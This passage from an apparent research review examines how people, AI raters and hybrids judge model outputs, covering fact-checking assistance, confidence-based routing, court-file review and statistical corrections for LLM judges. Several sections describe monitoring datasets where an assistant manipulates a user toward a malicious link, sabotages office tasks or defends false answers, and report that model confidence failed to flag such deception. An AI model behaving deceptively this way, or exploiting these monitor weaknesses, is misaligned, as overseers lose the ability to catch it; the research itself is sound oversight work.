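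People may therefore treat an explanation as a summary of the evidence and check the sources only if something looks wrong. That would be efficient if flawed explanations were usually easy to spot. The study can't show how raters behave when they get sources without a verdict, because every participant saw a verdict. In an early pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and several read the documents so closely that they ignored the model's output. The researchers then asked instead whether participants would use the model's prediction or do more research.

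Raters who see only evidence also depend on the search to find it. In the 2023 experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, both GPT-3.5 and the people who read the passages were less accurate. A model could also mislead raters by selecting quotations from only one side. Jain and colleagues' assistant had no incentive to do this, but a model trying to get a false claim accepted could do it without writing anything false.

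### When showing the verdict pays

The effect of any form of help depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of items that the model gets right, then

net effect = p × gain when the model is right − (1 − p) × loss when the model is wrong

Reasoning with verdicts produced a gain of 14.7 points when the model was right and a loss of about 16.5 when it was wrong. The model was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, so the net gain was about 2.4 points (0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5). Evidence produced a smaller gain of 8 points when the model was right, but also a gain of 2.5 when it was wrong, so its net gain was larger, at about 5.8 points.

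Reasoning with verdicts was 6.7 points better than evidence alone when the model was right and about 19 points worse when it was wrong. By the same formula, verdicts are the better choice if the model is right on more than about 74% of items. The 2023 experiment gives a similar break-even point for explanations and passages, about 70%, even though the models and raters were different.

The advantage of evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment depended partly on hybridization, which had left people with the sentences that were hardest for the model. On the full set, where the model was right 87.7% of the time, verdicts would beat evidence by about 3.5 points if the effects stayed the same. Jain and colleagues found that some other forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the model was more confident. But the model alone was more accurate on those sentences than people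 with any form of help, so this finding isn't a reason to show people verdicts there.

Accuracy can also rise only because people copy the model more, as participants in the 2022 study led by Anthropic may have done. People who copy the model more catch fewer of its mistakes.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up with Jain as the senior author, use two quantities that reveal this kind of copying. The opportunity is the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong, and the risk is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right. If human ratings replace the model's, accuracy changes by the opportunity minus the risk. For the 280 sentences, the split results imply:

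| What raters saw | Opportunity | Risk | Change from replacing the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 17.4% | +6.9 points |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 25.3% | 12.5% | +12.8 points |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | About 18% | 8.5% | About +9 points |

Verdicts reduced the risk the most, but they also reduced the opportunity by about a quarter. With evidence, raters corrected as many of the model's mistakes as before and rejected fewer of its correct answers.

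Like the verdict groups, assisted raters in the 2026 follow-up corrected fewer of the model's errors. On FACTS, a dataset of factual questions, a model without web search gave raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons. Accuracy was 26.3 points lower than without help. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions don't establish cause and effect, but a drop that large suggests assistance without sources can be much worse than none.

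### Bonuses and practice

Raters might have over-relied on the AI only because they weren't trying very hard. Checking a source takes effort, and raters paid by the hour earn no more for judging a difficult sentence correctly. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated three versions of the task with a bonus that doubled a rater's hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings with at least 80% accuracy.

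The bonus didn't significantly change overall accuracy in any version. It seemed to help unassisted raters on the sentences that the model got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61% to 67%. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts were still badly misled on those sentences, with an accuracy of around 40% based on the published coefficients, so the gap between them and unassisted raters was even larger than without the bonus. Raters who saw evidence were no longer significantly more accurate than unassisted raters (72.4% against 68.9%). This suggests that better-motivated people find some of the evidence themselves, although the difference between the results with and without the bonus could easily be due to chance.

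In a third wave, Jain and colleagues had raters judge all 1,918 sentences and opened the work to everyone who had taken part before. Unassisted raters were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, their individual accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the second wave. (For majority votes on all sentences, the improvement is hard to judge. The third wave reached 85.8%, but the paper gives the first wave's accuracy as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix.)

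Evidence no longer made a significant difference for these raters. Showing them the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a significant drop. Showing the full output without confidence had no significant effect when the researchers compared individual ratings.

Jain and colleagues interpret the improvement as practice, which is plausible, since some raters had also worked on fact-checking for other teams. But people who are good at a task may also be more likely to return to it, and the study doesn't separate learning from this selection. The sentences were the same in every wave, so some raters may have seen a sentence before. Raters could also join several of the third-wave experiments, so someone in the unassisted group might have learned from the assistant earlier, for example which search terms to use or which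 kinds of website to trust. That would make the assistant look less useful than it was.

Either explanation is a problem for a developer who tests assistance once and then relies on it for years. The raters who stay will probably be more skilled than those in the test, and assistance that helped beginners could make skilled raters perform worse.

### The 91.3% figure

The hybrid reached 91.3% with evidence-assisted majority votes, two points more than with unassisted votes, but the two figures come from different rounds with different raters. The unassisted votes came from the first wave, before anyone had practised. After the second wave, Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so they ran the evidence version again and let all earlier participants join.

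The third wave allows a fairer comparison, because both groups came from the same experienced pool:

| Round | Help | Majority vote on the 280 sentences | Hybrid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | None | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Extra round, open to earlier participants | Evidence | 84.5% | About 91.3% |
| Third wave, open to earlier participants | None | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Third wave, open to earlier participants | Evidence | About 80% | 90.5% |

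(The approximate figures for the third wave were calculated from the hybrid totals.) Experienced raters without help reached 90.3%, so about half of the two-point gain could have come from the raters rather than the evidence. In the third wave, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918.

The second wave gives a better estimate of how much evidence helps new raters. In that wave, evidence raised their individual accuracy by 6 points. If majority votes improved by the same amount, the hybrid's accuracy would rise by 0.146 × 6, or about 0.9 points, to roughly 90.2%. Evidence probably helps new raters, but the 91.3% figure overstates how much.

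The gain from hybridization itself, from 87.7% to 89.3%, is better supported. However, Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Choosing the threshold this way probably inflated the measured gain, as in the German essay study, and they acknowledge it as a key limitation.

The choice of threshold can't fully explain hybridization's advantage, because hybridization beat the model alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74. In the third wave, which used new human ratings, a threshold of 0.62 gave 90.3% without assistance, close to the 90.4% from the best threshold. But the sentences and the model's ratings hadn't changed, so this check can't rule out that the model happened to do unusually badly on these 280 sentences.

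The gain is also small in absolute terms. People judged about 30 more of the 280 sentences correctly than the model did. A rough calculation from the published test statistic gives a plausible range of 9 to 51 sentences, or 0.5 to 2.7 points of overall accuracy, without adjusting for the choice of threshold.

With only 280 sentences, mistakes in the gold labels could matter. The labels came from people, who may have overlooked the same evidence as the human raters. If a gold label is wrong and the human raters make the same mistake but the model doesn't, the humans are scored as right and the model as wrong. Correcting that label would reduce the human lead by two sentences, so correcting ten would reduce it from 30 sentences to 10. Jain and colleagues checked some of the labels and found them very accurate, but the 280 sentences were the ones on which the model was least certain, and they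 were probably harder than average for the labellers too.

A simple improvement would have been to choose the threshold on one set of sentences and measure accuracy on another. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this when it extended the approach to nine datasets, reserving 40% of the items for calibration.

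## Whether assisted raters beat the model alone on other tasks

The hybrid that Jain and colleagues built beat the model alone by a small margin, on one kind of task. For evidence on other tasks, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. It tended to do better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

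Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI is right on a share p of items. People correct a share c of its mistakes and spoil a share s of its right answers. The combination beats the AI only if

c / s > p / (1 − p)

To beat an AI that is right half the time, people only need to correct its mistakes at a somewhat higher rate than they spoil its right answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the first rate must be more than three times the second, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment needed a ratio of three but managed about two. People who know less than the AI will usually struggle to reach these ratios because they often can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

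The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so none of them used a model as recent as the ones below.

### Nine kinds of question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) tested whether the 2025 fact-checking result holds more widely. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources. Most were questions about long stories, logic puzzles, expert-level science and obscure facts. The other 306 were transcripts of an AI assistant, in three sets, and the rater had to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, a friendly tutor might be trying to get the user to click a malicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an agent might be sabotaging something while doing an ordinary office task. In Web of Lies, the assistant might be defending a false answer.

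GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. The researchers used its most common answer and its average stated confidence, which they adjusted to match how often it was right. About 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the same items, with at least three people per item. These "unassisted" people could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. If some of them asked a chatbot, their mistakes would have resembled GPT-5-mini's, so combining their answers with the model's would have helped less.

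The researchers dropped one source, SimpleQA Verified, because the model already scored 98.3% on it. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the confidence thresholds and tested the hybrid on the other 952:

| Material | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini | Hybrid | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
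| Puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

The hybrid's gain of 0.4 points amounts to four items, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. FACTS Search is the source most like the task Jain and colleagues used, so the result is consistent with theirs. But the researchers estimate that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect this small, so it can't show whether the gain is real.

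### The most that routing could gain

The last column of the table is calculated from how the answers overlapped, assuming a router that always picks the right party when only one is right. Both parties were right on 390 items, only the model on 266, only people on 85, and neither on 211. Perfect routing would therefore add 85 items, or 8.9 points, to the model's score, bringing it to 77.8%, the highest score possible by choosing between these two sets of answers.

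Even this ceiling overstates how much people can add, because they are sometimes right by luck. On a yes/no question, a coin toss would be right on half of the model's mistakes, and perfect routing would count all of those as human contributions. The model misjudged 49 of the test transcripts, and people were right on 28 of them, while coin tosses would have been right on 24 or 25. On SHADE-Arena, which seems to have the most room for improvement at 21.9 points, raters who guessed without reading the transcripts would have produced about 21.1 points.

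The researchers are more optimistic about the Hidden Agenda transcripts. When they read the disagreements, they saw that people caught social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. If that pattern holds, a developer could send possible social manipulation to people and leave technical threats to the model. But people and the model disagreed on only about 13 Hidden Agenda items in the test set, and the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing who was right, so it needs a test on new transcripts.

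### Why the model's confidence missed these items

A confidence threshold works if the model is unsure on the items where people would do better. Here, GPT-5-mini was least sure on the items that nobody got right:

| Who was right | Items | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

A low threshold mostly sends people questions they can't answer either. A higher one sends them more of the 85 useful items, but also questions that the model was answering correctly, and there are three times as many of those. The rule the researchers tested sent people only 9 of the 85. The other 76 had an average confidence of 0.70. Even the best single threshold, chosen in hindsight on the test items, would have reached only 69.5%.

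So the model's confidence indicated how hard a question was, but routing should depend on whether a person would do better than the model. In the fact-checking study, people did do better on the harder questions, getting 71% of the sentences right when the model's accuracy fell to about 61%. In the new study, people did no better than the model even on the 122 test items where it was least confident for each source. Their majority vote was right on 35.2% of these items, compared with 37.7% for the model, so handing over all 122 would have meant three fewer correct answers.

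On the transcripts, confidence didn't help identify which verdicts were wrong. When a correct verdict and an incorrect one were paired at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only about half the time. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating and adjusting confidence, and none did noticeably better. The usual adjustments can't fix this because they change the confidence values without reliably ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. This is worrying for oversight, since catching a deceptive assistant is one of the main reasons to want a human check.

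### Two suggestions instead of one

The researchers also tried to improve people's accuracy on the low-confidence items. In one condition, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a lead of two answers out of 366.

Suggestions helped more when the model's main answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items, from 43.5% to 60.9%, but only by 5.3 points on the items the model got wrong, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which wasn't significant. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. On the items the model got wrong, 61% of people's answers did follow one of its suggestions, though its second suggestion was sometimes right when its first was wrong. A rough calculation from the published intervals also suggests that the 12-point gap between the two gains could be due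 to chance. Suggestions didn't make people good at catching the model's mistakes, but these results don't show that they made people worse at it on average, since accuracy on those items rose slightly.

Assisted raters did over-rely on the suggestions for some items, though. Among all 191 low-confidence items, including those reserved for setting thresholds, the researchers found 15 where both suggestions were wrong and an assisted majority followed them, although an unassisted majority had been right. Eight of these were FACTS Search questions. Assisted raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

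Majority voting removed most of the benefit of the suggestions. Without suggestions, voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. With suggestions, voting raised it only from 38.3% to 38.5%, presumably because people who have read the same two suggestions make more similar mistakes. Assisted majorities got 47 items right, and the model got 46. Assisted majorities corrected 17 of the model's mistakes, compared with 19 for unassisted majorities.

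A developer who can afford only one rater per item would therefore gain much more from this kind of help than one who already uses three.

### Splitting a question into parts

In the other condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. People had to answer those on which its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined everything into a final answer. By majority vote, the results varied enormously between sources:

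| Material | Items | People alone | Split into parts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Three sets of transcripts | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

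The method suited FACTS Search, where a question might require finding two dates and then the person who fits both. People could look up each fact separately. The improvement on QuALITY is little evidence about people's contribution, because the model answered 99.5% of the smaller questions itself and scored the same as it did alone. On GPQA Diamond, many problems required combining several kinds of chemical evidence, and the model sometimes gave confident but wrong answers to every part.

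On the transcripts, the method produced questions that didn't address the original one. For one conversation, in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A score of zero out of 17 is still strange for a yes/no question, because about a third of the transcripts in the full collection were innocent, so answering "no" every time should have got some right. The combined answers were probably not usable verdicts.

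The method no longer does badly when the transcripts are excluded. It got 36 of the other 105 items right, about the same as unassisted people (34) and the model (32). Better instructions might fix the problem with the transcripts, for example by requiring that one of the smaller questions be the question the rater has to answer. The researchers suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

### Law students and court files

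*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes to check each debt collector's request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

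Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, searches a case file of about 55 pages for evidence on each requirement. It extracts quotations and tables, and ordinary software then checks that each one appears in the file. The model receives only the extracts that pass, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and writes a short explanation with links to the highlighted passages.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student was to review 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each. The gold label was the majority verdict of three trained research assistants, who took about 14 minutes per case. Accuracy on the seven requirements was as follows:

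| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Proof of the balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
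| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88.3% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

(The last column and the averages were calculated from the published figures.) The abstract says that assisted students were 6.0% more accurate in relative terms, or 5.3 percentage points. They were also about 26% faster, whereas the crowdworkers and fact-checkers in earlier experiments mostly took longer with help.

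Accuracy is a poor summary here because defects were rare. As the last column shows, someone who accepted every requirement would have scored slightly higher than the assisted students while catching no defects. Counts of defects caught and false alarms are more informative. The published figures imply that unassisted students caught 67 of 89 defects and raised about 145 false alarms, while assisted students caught 75 and raised about 77. The assistant roughly halved the false alarms, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Six of the eight additional defects caught involved a single requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint.

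Reducing false alarms might matter less in the real court, which seems to accept requests it should reject. In a sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none, although Worledge and colleagues found serious defects in six. They suggest that court staff could improve more at catching defects than the students did, because the students were already quite willing to reject a case. That is plausible, but hurried staff might also accept the assistant's recommendations without opening the links. A planned year-long study with the court should help settle this.

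The analysis also uses 408 reviews, or 204 per group, with no explanation of why this is fewer than the 792 that 66 students would have produced by reviewing 12 cases each.

### How often the students overrode the assistant

Assisted students beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by about one point on average, which wasn't statistically significant. Despite this small difference, the students probably overrode the assistant often. Across the 1,428 verdicts, the assistant made about 106 mistakes and the assisted students made about 91. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they caught 54, just over half, they must also have rejected about 39 of its correct recommendations to end up with 91 mistakes.

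The students would have corrected about 51% of the assistant's mistakes and spoiled about 3% of its correct answers, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Under the condition at the start of this section, they needed a ratio of about 12.5 to 1 to beat the assistant.

Assisted students still over-relied on the assistant to some extent. On most requirements, they accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that unassisted students judged correctly. These losses were small compared with the gains on requirements where the assistant was right and unassisted students were wrong. As in the calculation for fact-checkers who saw a verdict, this balance depends on the assistant's accuracy, which was about 93% here.

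### What might explain the difference

The two studies' results differ less when measured against the same baseline. The court study's headline result compares assisted students with unassisted ones. Assisted students scored only about one point higher than the model alone, and people who saw GPT-5-mini's two suggestions scored 0.6 points higher. Neither difference is reliable. The court study shows more clearly that assistance can make people faster and much more accurate, and that they can still catch many of the assistant's mistakes.

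Checkable evidence is probably an important reason. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can click the link and see the date on the page, while finding it without help might mean searching 55 pages. All four requirements with the largest time savings involved searching several pages of evidence for specific facts, and three of them also had the largest gains in accuracy. In the May 2026 study, two suggestions raised individual accuracy on the long stories from 35.4% to 54.2%, apparently because people could look for the passage that would confirm an answer. A rater who doesn't understand a chemistry problem has no comparable way to check a suggestion.

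The student reviewers were also closer to the model in ability. Without assistance, they were about four points less accurate than the assistant, while the online raters were 19 points less accurate than GPT-5-mini. The students had legal training, a practice session and one kind of case to review, whereas the online raters had to switch between stories, puzzles and conversations.

The items also differed in difficulty. People saw GPT-5-mini's suggestions only on the questions where it was least confident, and it was right on 38% of those. The court assistant helped with every requirement, including the easy ones, which makes it look better by comparison.

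The two studies differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which explanation matters more. An experiment could give some law students the court assistant's verdicts without the quotations, and give online raters the verdicts with the quotations. If the students lost most of their advantage without the quotations, the evidence would be the main cause of that advantage. If the online raters did poorly even with the quotations, training and legal knowledge would matter more.

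The age of the models limits both results. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, from August 2025. Both are far behind the best models of late 2026. SimpleQA Verified gives some idea of how the other tasks might turn out with a stronger model. GPT-5-mini missed only three of its 180 test items, so perfect routing could have added at most 1.7 points. To beat the model alone, people who reviewed all 180 answers would have had to correct wrong answers at more than 59 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones.

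### A leaderboard for judges

Rishub Jain, who led the 2025 fact-checking study and directed the May 2026 one, has left Google DeepMind to start the nonprofit Sampura Research with his former colleague Joshua Jacob. It has about $11 million in grants and pledges from Coefficient Giving. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presents Sampura as a response to companies that use AI to oversee AI.

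Sampura plans to spend its first six months working on better judges. A judge is any person, model or combination of the two that assesses whether an AI behaved correctly and as intended. A public leaderboard would compare all three kinds on the same cases. Jain and Jacob accept that models alone might perform best, but they don't want to assume so.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of a policy research centre, questions general benchmarks. In AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, she points out that regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose, not as safe in general, and asks for tests tied to specific uses of AI. The May 2026 results support her view. The average gain was 0.4 points, but hybrids gained 1.7 points on factual questions and none on deception. A leaderboard could meet much of this objection by reporting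 each task separately and showing how many of the model's mistakes a hybrid corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

Scoring each task separately would also require many more cases. Suppose a hybrid changes 5% of the model's verdicts, 3% from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. Detecting that one-point gain in accuracy with 80% probability would take about 3,900 cases for each task.

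One reader of Sampura's announcement asked how a leaderboard could score judgements about cultural bias or a user's dependence on a companion chatbot, when reasonable people disagree about the right verdict. Recording the range of human verdicts would be more honest than declaring one correct, but it would make the ranking harder to interpret. The same reader doubted that Sampura could avoid the problem it wants to solve, since a team that keeps improving its judges against a fixed score may end up with judges that merely score well. Hidden test cases would protect against memorised answers, but they wouldn't help if the score measured the wrong thing.

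The reader also saw a tension in Sampura's aim of helping safety more than it helps general AI development. Sampura wants its methods to work on ordinary tests of ability too, and a better judge of code or facts is useful to anyone who trains a model. Advancing safety and general development equally might still be worthwhile, but that is a weaker claim than the one Sampura makes.

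## Correcting a model rater's scores with human labels

Hybrids and assisted raters aim to get each verdict right, but a developer often needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. This is easier, because the developer can correct the figure by knowing roughly how many mistakes the rater makes and in which direction. Usually, the model rater grades every answer, people grade a random sample of them, and the developer uses the human grades to correct the overall figure.

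### Why a raw pass rate is biased

Two rates describe the errors of a rater that gives yes/no verdicts. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the rater passes a share

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Suppose model A gets 60% of its answers right, and the rater has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Out of 1,000 answers, the rater passes 540 of the 600 correct ones and 120 of the 400 incorrect ones, so model A's pass rate is 66%. Collecting more model ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. With 10,000 ratings, the usual 95% margin of error is about ±0.9 points, but the pass rate would still be about six points too high.

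The same rater would underrate a better model. It passes 30% of the answers from a model that is always wrong and 90% of those from a model that is always right, so the scores it gives range only from 30% to 90%. It overrates models whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above that, and a real gain of ten points is measured as six.

This rater agrees with the truth on 82% of model A's answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a rater with 82% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to 18 points, and that its bias can differ from model to model. A developer would need agreement above 99% to be sure of correctly ranking two models a couple of points apart by their raw pass rates. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4's answers served as the answer key for the MMLU exam questions. GPT-4 was right on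 84% of them, but the key still ranked stronger models in the wrong order, because a model lost a point whenever it correctly answered a question that GPT-4 had got wrong.

Significance tests don't protect against this bias. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tests on raw model ratings produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the model's agreement with people was "almost perfect". Presumably such a rater has so little random error that even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference where no real one exists.

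### Solving for the true rate

A developer who knows both error rates can solve the equation for θ. Grouping the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

Subtracting (1 − q0) from both sides and dividing by (q0 + q1 − 1) then gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60, which is the true rate. The formula, called the Rogan-Gladen correction, dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model raters.

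The developer has to estimate q0 and q1 from the labelled sample, and the formula magnifies any error in the estimates. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the rater separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses at random. An error of 3 points in the numerator becomes 5 points in the result when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1.

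Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini rating six older chatbots. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank chatbots of similar quality. The researchers also compared seven raters, including Claude Opus 4.6. For all seven, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate. Their formula implies that a rater with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before this correction can be more precise than the labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for this on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

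The correction is imprecise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the rater's error rates, even though they also show directly how often the model being evaluated was right.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information. The developer calculates the rater's average error on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the rater's overall pass rate:

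PPI estimate = rater's overall pass rate − (rater's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 63 of 100 labelled answers, the rater passes 70 of the same 100, and the rater passes 66% of all answers. The rater's pass rate on the sample is 7 points too high, so PPI subtracts 7 points from 66% to get 59%, close to the true 60%. Starting from the human pass rate of 63% gives the same estimate. The rater's pass rate was 4 points higher on the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain unusually good answers, so PPI lowers the 63% by 4 points.

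Since the rater is unreliable, part of that four-point difference is noise, and the full adjustment is too large. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter, λ, that shrinks it:

PPI++ estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (rater's overall pass rate − rater's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the rater. With unlimited model ratings, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between ratings and labels divided by the variance of the ratings. For model A, that is 0.144 / 0.2244, or about 0.64, and the estimate becomes 63 − 0.64 × 4, or 60.4%.

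*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of all three methods. We can use them to calculate how many human labels alone would match the precision of 100 human labels combined with model ratings. With human labels alone, each label has a variance of θ(1 − θ), or 0.24. Under PPI with unlimited model ratings, only the variance of the rater's error matters. The rater is wrong on 18% of answers and its average error is 0.06, so this variance is 0.18 − 0.06², or 0.1764. The 100 labels therefore give the same precision as 100 × 0.24 / 0.1764, or about 136, human labels alone. PPI++ reduces the variance to 0.24 × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between ratings and labels. Here ρ² is about 0.385, so the 100 labels give the same precision as about 163 human labels alone.

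The same formulas give very different results for a stronger model. The second column below assumes a model that is right 90% of the time and a rater with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.67:

| Method | What 100 labels are worth: model A (60% right) | What 100 labels are worth: stronger model (90% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 63 | 21 |
| PPI | 136 | 63 |
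| PPI++ | 163 | 121 |

The rater agrees with the truth slightly more often for the stronger model (85% against 82%), but its ratings are much less useful for that model, and plain PPI does worse than using the human labels alone. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens whenever the variance of the ratings is more than twice their covariance with the labels. PPI++ avoids the problem by choosing a smaller λ, and with enough labels it is never less precise than the labels alone. With few labels, λ is a rough estimate, so Arawjo's software package, evalstats, pulls it towards a more stable value.

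One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction over PPI is that it can still work when the labelled sample and the full set have different proportions of correct answers. PPI assumes that the rater's average error is the same in both, but that error depends on the proportion of correct answers. Suppose the labels came from an older model that was right only 30% of the time. The rater would have passed 48% of that model's answers, an average error of 18 points, so PPI would wrongly lower model A's score from 66% to 48%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 60%, as long as the rater's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models.

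### The limit on saving labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no scores, a randomly chosen labelled sample and an unbiased method, adding model ratings is equivalent to having at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels, however many ratings the developer collects. PPI++ already reaches that limit, so no other method can do better under those conditions.

They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the rater's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, a rater can at most double the value of the labels. This condition is common, since developers often evaluate a new model with an older one that is no better at the task. When questions have two possible answers and the rater judges by answering them itself, its agreement equals its accuracy, so the condition means that the rater is no more accurate than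 the model it judges.

The theorem doesn't cover model A, because the rater's agreement of 82% is well above A's score of 60%. The general limit still applies and gives the 163 in the table. The theorem does cover the stronger model, whose score of 90% is above the rater's agreement of 85%. For that model, the limit is 121, well below the 200 that the theorem allows.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that yes/no ratings more than doubled the value of the human labels only when the best models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the rater's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat, slightly more than doubling the labels' value for a model only about 5% less accurate than its rater. Larger gains are also possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the rater can then be more reliable than the model.

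*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a more modest saving on a real task, judging whether a shopping search returned relevant products. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the precision of 48 human labels alone. With the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku, the equivalent was about 40 labels. The gains levelled off at about 100 model ratings per human label, so 3,000 ratings did nearly as well as 60,000. Rating all 60,000 queries with Sonnet had cost $946, most of which went to ratings that added almost no precision.

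### Correcting one model with another model's errors

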